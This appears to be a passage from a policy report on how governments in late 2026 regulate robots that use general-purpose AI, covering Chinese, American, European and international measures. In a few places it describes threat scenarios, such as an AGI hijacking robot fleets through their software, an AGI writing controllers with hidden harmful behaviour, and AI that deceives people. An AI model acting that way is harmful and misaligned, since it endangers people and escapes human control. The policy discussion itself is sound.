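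China's controls had not yet taken effect in early December, so the only visible effect was on share prices. Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2 percent after the announcement (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). Investors may have been more worried about delays than refusals. The effect of the controls once in force depends on how quickly the ministry grants licenses and how strictly it interprets the rules on software.

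### Why these rules are easier to enforce

Both governments chose rules that officials can check largely from documents. A manufacturer that wants FCC authorization must certify that its robot is not on the covered list, which requires calculating the share of American parts. Invoices and factory records can confirm or disprove that calculation years later. Officials don't have to switch on a robot to check whether its importer has an authorization for that model.

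A manufacturer could still cheat by overstating the price of its American parts, or a Chinese supplier could route its motors through an American subsidiary that relabels them. But investigators have long experience with these ordinary customs frauds. An auditor who suspects a false invoice can ask the supplier for its own copy, but has no similar record to check when a company claims that its neural network is too limited to count as AGI.

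Checking robots against China's thresholds requires some physical tests, but most are simple enough for customs officers, such as weighing a robot or measuring how high it climbs. Exporters whose robots come close to a threshold must declare that the robots are not controlled and list their specifications, and customs can hold any shipment whose declaration it doubts. This puts the burden on the exporter, who loses money each day a shipment is held. A regulator could use the same method for robots just below a limit on memory or strength.

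A robot's top speed can depend on software, so a manufacturer might export a robot dog limited to 19 kilometers per hour and remove the limit after delivery. It could not change the robot's weight this way. China's rules on software will be harder to enforce than limits on speed or weight, because an engineer can send a training system abroad over the internet, leaving customs no shipment to hold. The ministry will have to rely mainly on companies applying for licenses and on penalties for those it catches exporting without one.

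An American ban on AGI in robots could use the FCC's equipment authorization process, because nearly every new robot already goes through it. The FCC could require each manufacturer to name the model in its robot's controller and certify that the model is on an approved list. That would be better than building a new agency, though Congress would probably have to change the law, since the covered list deals with threats to national security and public safety in communications equipment. Authorization would only establish what the manufacturer declared before the sale, so a robot, even one made in the United States, could be authorized and then connect to a forbidden model.

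## Domestic limits and talks between governments in late 2026

Import bans and export controls mostly restrict trade with other countries. The limits governments place on their own companies and the promises they make to each other are better evidence of whether rivals would match a limit on AGI in robots. By early December 2026, China had issued or planned many domestic rules for robots, two members of the US Congress had proposed banning the most capable AI altogether, and several leaders had called for humans to stay in control of AI, but none of these steps had kept a general-purpose model out of a robot.

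### China's rules on humanlike AI

On April 10, 2026, five Chinese agencies issued interim measures on AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer continuing emotional contact. The measures took effect on July 15 and mainly target AI companions. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not mention robots. The measures cover emotional care and companionship through text, images, sound, video and similar formats, so they probably apply to companion robots. They exclude work assistants, customer service and other services without continuing emotional contact, so they do not apply to a humanoid robot that sorts parcels.

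According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, make the service easy to leave, and not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They must also assess the service's safety before launch, after new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial regulators review the assessments every year and can inspect a provider that has not done one.

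The fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which would cost a large provider far more. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it, so regulators can rely on a few large companies to enforce the rule. This would work less well for a companion robot with preinstalled software.

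None of these duties depends on how capable the model is. The measures cover a small, simple model if people confide in it, but not the strongest model available if it only drives a forklift.

Another Chinese rule, issued by ten government departments in the spring of 2026, is more relevant to concerns about capable robots. It sets out procedures for the ethical review of AI research. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, explain that an organization normally reviews its own projects, but three kinds also need a review by experts convened by the authorities. One kind is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. Duan and colleagues, who are lawyers advising companies, think some industrial robots could fall into this group. Companion robots could fall into another, which covers systems that strongly affect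 people's emotions or health.

An expert review could in principle stop a company from developing a robot that nobody could control. But the reviewers assess broad qualities such as fairness, privacy and controllability, with no fixed limit on a model's capabilities. The authorities can also waive the review if another approval process already covers ethics.

### Standards for humanoids

On February 28, 2026, the Chinese industry ministry's committee for humanoid and embodied AI standards published its first overall plan, which Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) describes. The plan has six parts: common foundations, AI models and computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The part on AI covers the robot's "big brain" and "small brain", which roughly correspond to the planner and the software that controls movement. It provides for standards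 on how developers train and install these models, but does not exclude any model.

In a draft guideline in August, the ministry went further and proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including a common method of grading what humanoids can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A regulator could use such grades to keep the most capable robots out of certain places. The ministry, however, wants common standards to help the industry grow. In June, it helped launch a program to build up the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units.

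The August draft also proposes a unique identifier for every humanoid. Beijing launched a system of this kind in June. *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) describes a platform that can track each robot from development through sale and repair to recycling. Inspectors would need a register like this to select robots for random checks.

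On November 30, the day China announced its export controls on legged robots, the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. A robot should have a visible marker and must not pass itself off as human, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). People must be able to take control of a robot and to pause, adjust or stop what it is doing.

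The guidelines also require developers of highly autonomous robots, such as those that keep learning and change their own behavior, to ensure that humans can supervise and interrupt everything the robots do, and to specify which decisions need a person's confirmation, Xinhua reports. Developers should also reassess the risks after a major technical update, a new function or an increase in autonomy, according to Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026). Gong Ke, a member of the committee that wrote the guidelines, told the newspaper that mistaken decisions by software can often be undone, whereas a robot's mistake may be irreversible.

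This is the closest any of these Chinese documents comes to a capability limit, and it directly addresses the overnight update that worries supporters of a ban. But the limit depends on the quality of human supervision, so a company could use a stronger model if it also supervised the robot better. The guidelines are also only for researchers' reference, according to People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026), so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

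### The planned ethics standard

A mandatory standard may follow. On December 2, the industry ministry announced a plan for a national standard on the ethical design of humanoids, along with eight others on subjects such as mechanical safety and data recording. From December 3 to 9, the public can comment on the project to write the standard. The requirements could still change, and no manufacturer has to meet them yet.

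Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists the requirements the ministry wants to include. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how easily an inspector could check each one.

| Planned requirement | Could an inspector check it? |
|---|---|
| Robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot while switched on | Yes, by switching it on |
| One-touch switch that turns off emotional mode | Mostly, though someone must define "emotional" |
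| User must confirm before intimate physical contact | Partly, by trying a range of situations |
| Unique code that nobody can alter | Yes for the code, but testing its security takes a laboratory |
| No encouraging emotional dependence | With difficulty, since dependence develops over months |
| Encrypted biometric data and deletion within set times | Only with access to the company's servers as well as the robot |
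| Permanent erasure of data when the robot is scrapped | Yes, by examining some scrapped robots |

These requirements are much easier to check than a ban on AGI because most of them concern behavior that an inspector can observe. An inspector can press a button and see whether the robot stops saying that it missed its owner, without knowing which model the robot uses. The inspector would need the company's records to check the rules on dependence and data.

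None of the listed requirements limits how capable the model may be. A humanoid running Astra could meet them all and still improvise a way into a locked room if someone hijacked it. The unalterable code would help enforce a ban only if the regulator also recorded which software each robot was supposed to run. The separate data-recording standard might provide some of that information if it requires the robot to log its model version.

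Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the manufacturers UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to write the ethics standard. Their knowledge of what is technically possible should make the rules more practical, but they also have an interest in rules that let them sell better robots.

### The American bill to ban superintelligence

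On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban the most capable AI, pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. A company could also face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves the company.

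The sponsors' summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention robots, but a ban on a model would also keep it out of every robot. Whether the ban would include a human-level model depends largely on whether the bill covers AI that matches human cognition or only AI that exceeds it. The summary defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which covers AGI in the usual sense. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), both describe the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

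If the law covered AI that matched human abilities, nobody could legally build or use AGI, in a robot or anywhere else. The definition also includes models that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to stop suggesting that Astra might qualify as AGI.

If the law covered only AI that exceeded human abilities, a human-level model could escape the main definition. It might still be banned under another part of the bill, which Roll Call reports would prohibit any system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, a ban on the ability to deceive would cover almost any human-level model, and probably some models already on sale. The new department would have to decide how broadly to interpret it.

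The pause would do less to keep general-purpose AI out of robots because it applies to development. People could presumably keep connecting existing models to robots during the pause, unless those models were banned. After the pause, a developer would need federal approval before releasing an advanced model to the public. The department could make approval conditional on customers keeping the model out of robots, but the sponsors' summary does not require it to consider such a condition.

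The bill's definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but it does not mention physical skill, so in some cases it is a poor test for someone worried mainly about robots. It could allow a robot foundation model that controlled a robot's hands very well but knew little about anything else, and ban a model that matched human thinking even if it failed every attempt to insert a plug, as Astra did in one set of tests.

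### Limiting the model or limiting the body

A ban on building AGI would prevent some dangers that a ban on using it in robot controllers would not. In RAND's port attack scenario, an AGI outside the robots hijacks them through their existing software. Without that AGI, the attack could not happen in that form, although criminals could still attack the same machines with weaker tools. A ban on building AGI would also prevent an AGI from writing narrow controllers with hidden harmful behavior. It would be easier to monitor than a ban on AGI in robot controllers, at least while training an AGI still required a large data center.

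A permanent ban on AGI would rule out many more uses than RAND's proposal, which gives up only its use in robots and leaves it available for office and laboratory work. Under a ban, a hospital could not use AGI to diagnose patients, even on a computer that controls no robot. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and expressed excitement about possible medical breakthroughs, but a permanent ban would presumably rule out some of them.

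Limits on the robot's body would avoid most of this cost and would work against attackers that a ban on models cannot stop. A criminal can keep a model that is already on a private computer even if Congress bans it, but gains less from hijacking a slow cart without arms than from hijacking a humanoid. Inspectors can also check these limits by weighing and measuring the robot, as China's customs officers will under the new export controls. However, a weak body limits honest users as much as hijackers, and would not stop an AI from attacking computers or hiring people.

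Of the two, limits on robots' bodies look easier to introduce soon, especially in refineries, ports and other sensitive places. They would not satisfy Sanders and Casar, who worry about losing control of AI in general, which could also cause harm without robots.

### The bill's prospects

ABC News reported in September that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much less sweeping AI rules. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but some groups that want tighter regulation have not backed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the issue seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

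The bill would impose a ban and a pause in the United States without waiting for other countries. It would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Critics make the same objection to a national ban on AGI in robots.

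President Trump is a more immediate obstacle. At the United Nations in September, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, Roll Call reports. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He has also said some guardrails are acceptable if they do not leave the United States far behind China. A rule that restricted only American robots would have difficulty meeting that condition.

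### European rules for robots that use general-purpose models

The European Union regulates these robots through two laws, neither of which bans general-purpose models from robots. The Machinery Regulation covers the machine itself and generally applies from January 20, 2027. If a robot's control system can change its own behavior through learning, the robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Some machines that use machine learning for safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes near, also need assessment by an outside body.

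The limit on tasks could restrict a general-purpose robot severely or hardly at all, depending on how the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is carrying trays, the robot is not allowed to start cooking. If it is "household work", almost anything in a home could count, but the manufacturer would have to show that the robot was safe in far more situations. It is also debatable whether the law's phrase "self-evolving behaviour" covers a model that stays fixed after training, as most large models do.

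A person who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan for can take on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities if the change creates a new danger. This would apply to some owners who connect a powerful model to a simple robot. A manufacturer that planned for upgrades from the start could avoid this rule, but it would still have had to consider those upgrades when it assessed the robot's safety.

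The AI Act deals with the software. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not anyone puts the model in a robot. The main requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as managing workers or running critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as toys.

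Duan and colleagues note that Europe, China and some American states now require, or soon will require, certain AI systems to disclose that they are not human. The requirement appears in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in China's measures on humanlike AI, and in a law on companion chatbots that California passed in 2025. This is evidence that rivals can adopt similar limits without first agreeing on them.

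Disclosure rules are weak evidence that governments would match a ban on AGI in robots. Disclosure costs a company very little, and a government that requires it protects its own citizens even if other countries do not require it. This resembles the version of the payoff example in which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A ban on AGI in robots could cost a country much more in exports and productivity, so governments would care far more about whether others had adopted it too.

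### Appeals at the United Nations

World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. On September 21, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that humans must keep control of AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger controls on AI. This written commitment leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, a humanoid running AGI might count as being under human control if its owner could switch it off.

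In a speech that week, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned about killer robots, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons already cover. His warning did not address care robots or delivery robots running general-purpose AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face told the Security Council they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Goemans and colleagues argue that tests of a model alone may miss the abilities it gains from a body. Common standards would therefore help with robots only if they included tests on robots.

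Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. If a country adopted such rules alone, exclusion would make them less costly for its own manufacturers, because foreign competitors would have to follow the same rules to sell there. Countries with large markets could do this without waiting for a treaty. Exclusion would not help their manufacturers compete for buyers in countries without such rules.

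### Trump and Xi

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the same week as the UN speeches. After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither restricts companies or robots, but the channel might help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

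Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own written account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this does not establish that the United States accepted specific obligations.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The agreement Bessent described could affect military robots, but it would not prevent either army from putting AGI in them as long as a person took part in the decisions. None of the reported statements from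 Shenzhen mentions civilian robots.

These remarks have some value. Abraham and colleagues argue that restraint depends on each side knowing that the other sees the danger, and Beijing can more easily believe this about Washington if Trump talks publicly about guardrails. But Trump opposed robust regulation in the same month, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt how much his talk of guardrails meant. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would show each government more about what the other was doing than remarks would, though robots would still be harder to check than data centers.

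### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027 and plans to use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

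The Compact is only a proposal, so no government has committed to anything under it yet. Robots are not one of its four subjects, but two of them could easily include robots. Governments could agree, for example, to report hijackings of robot fleets, or to let outside experts test general-purpose models on a few standard robots. Either would be a much smaller concession than a ban on AGI in controllers and would not require China to give up the goal of general-purpose robots.

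Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would therefore be asking China and the United States to accept principles it had not yet put into an AI law of its own.
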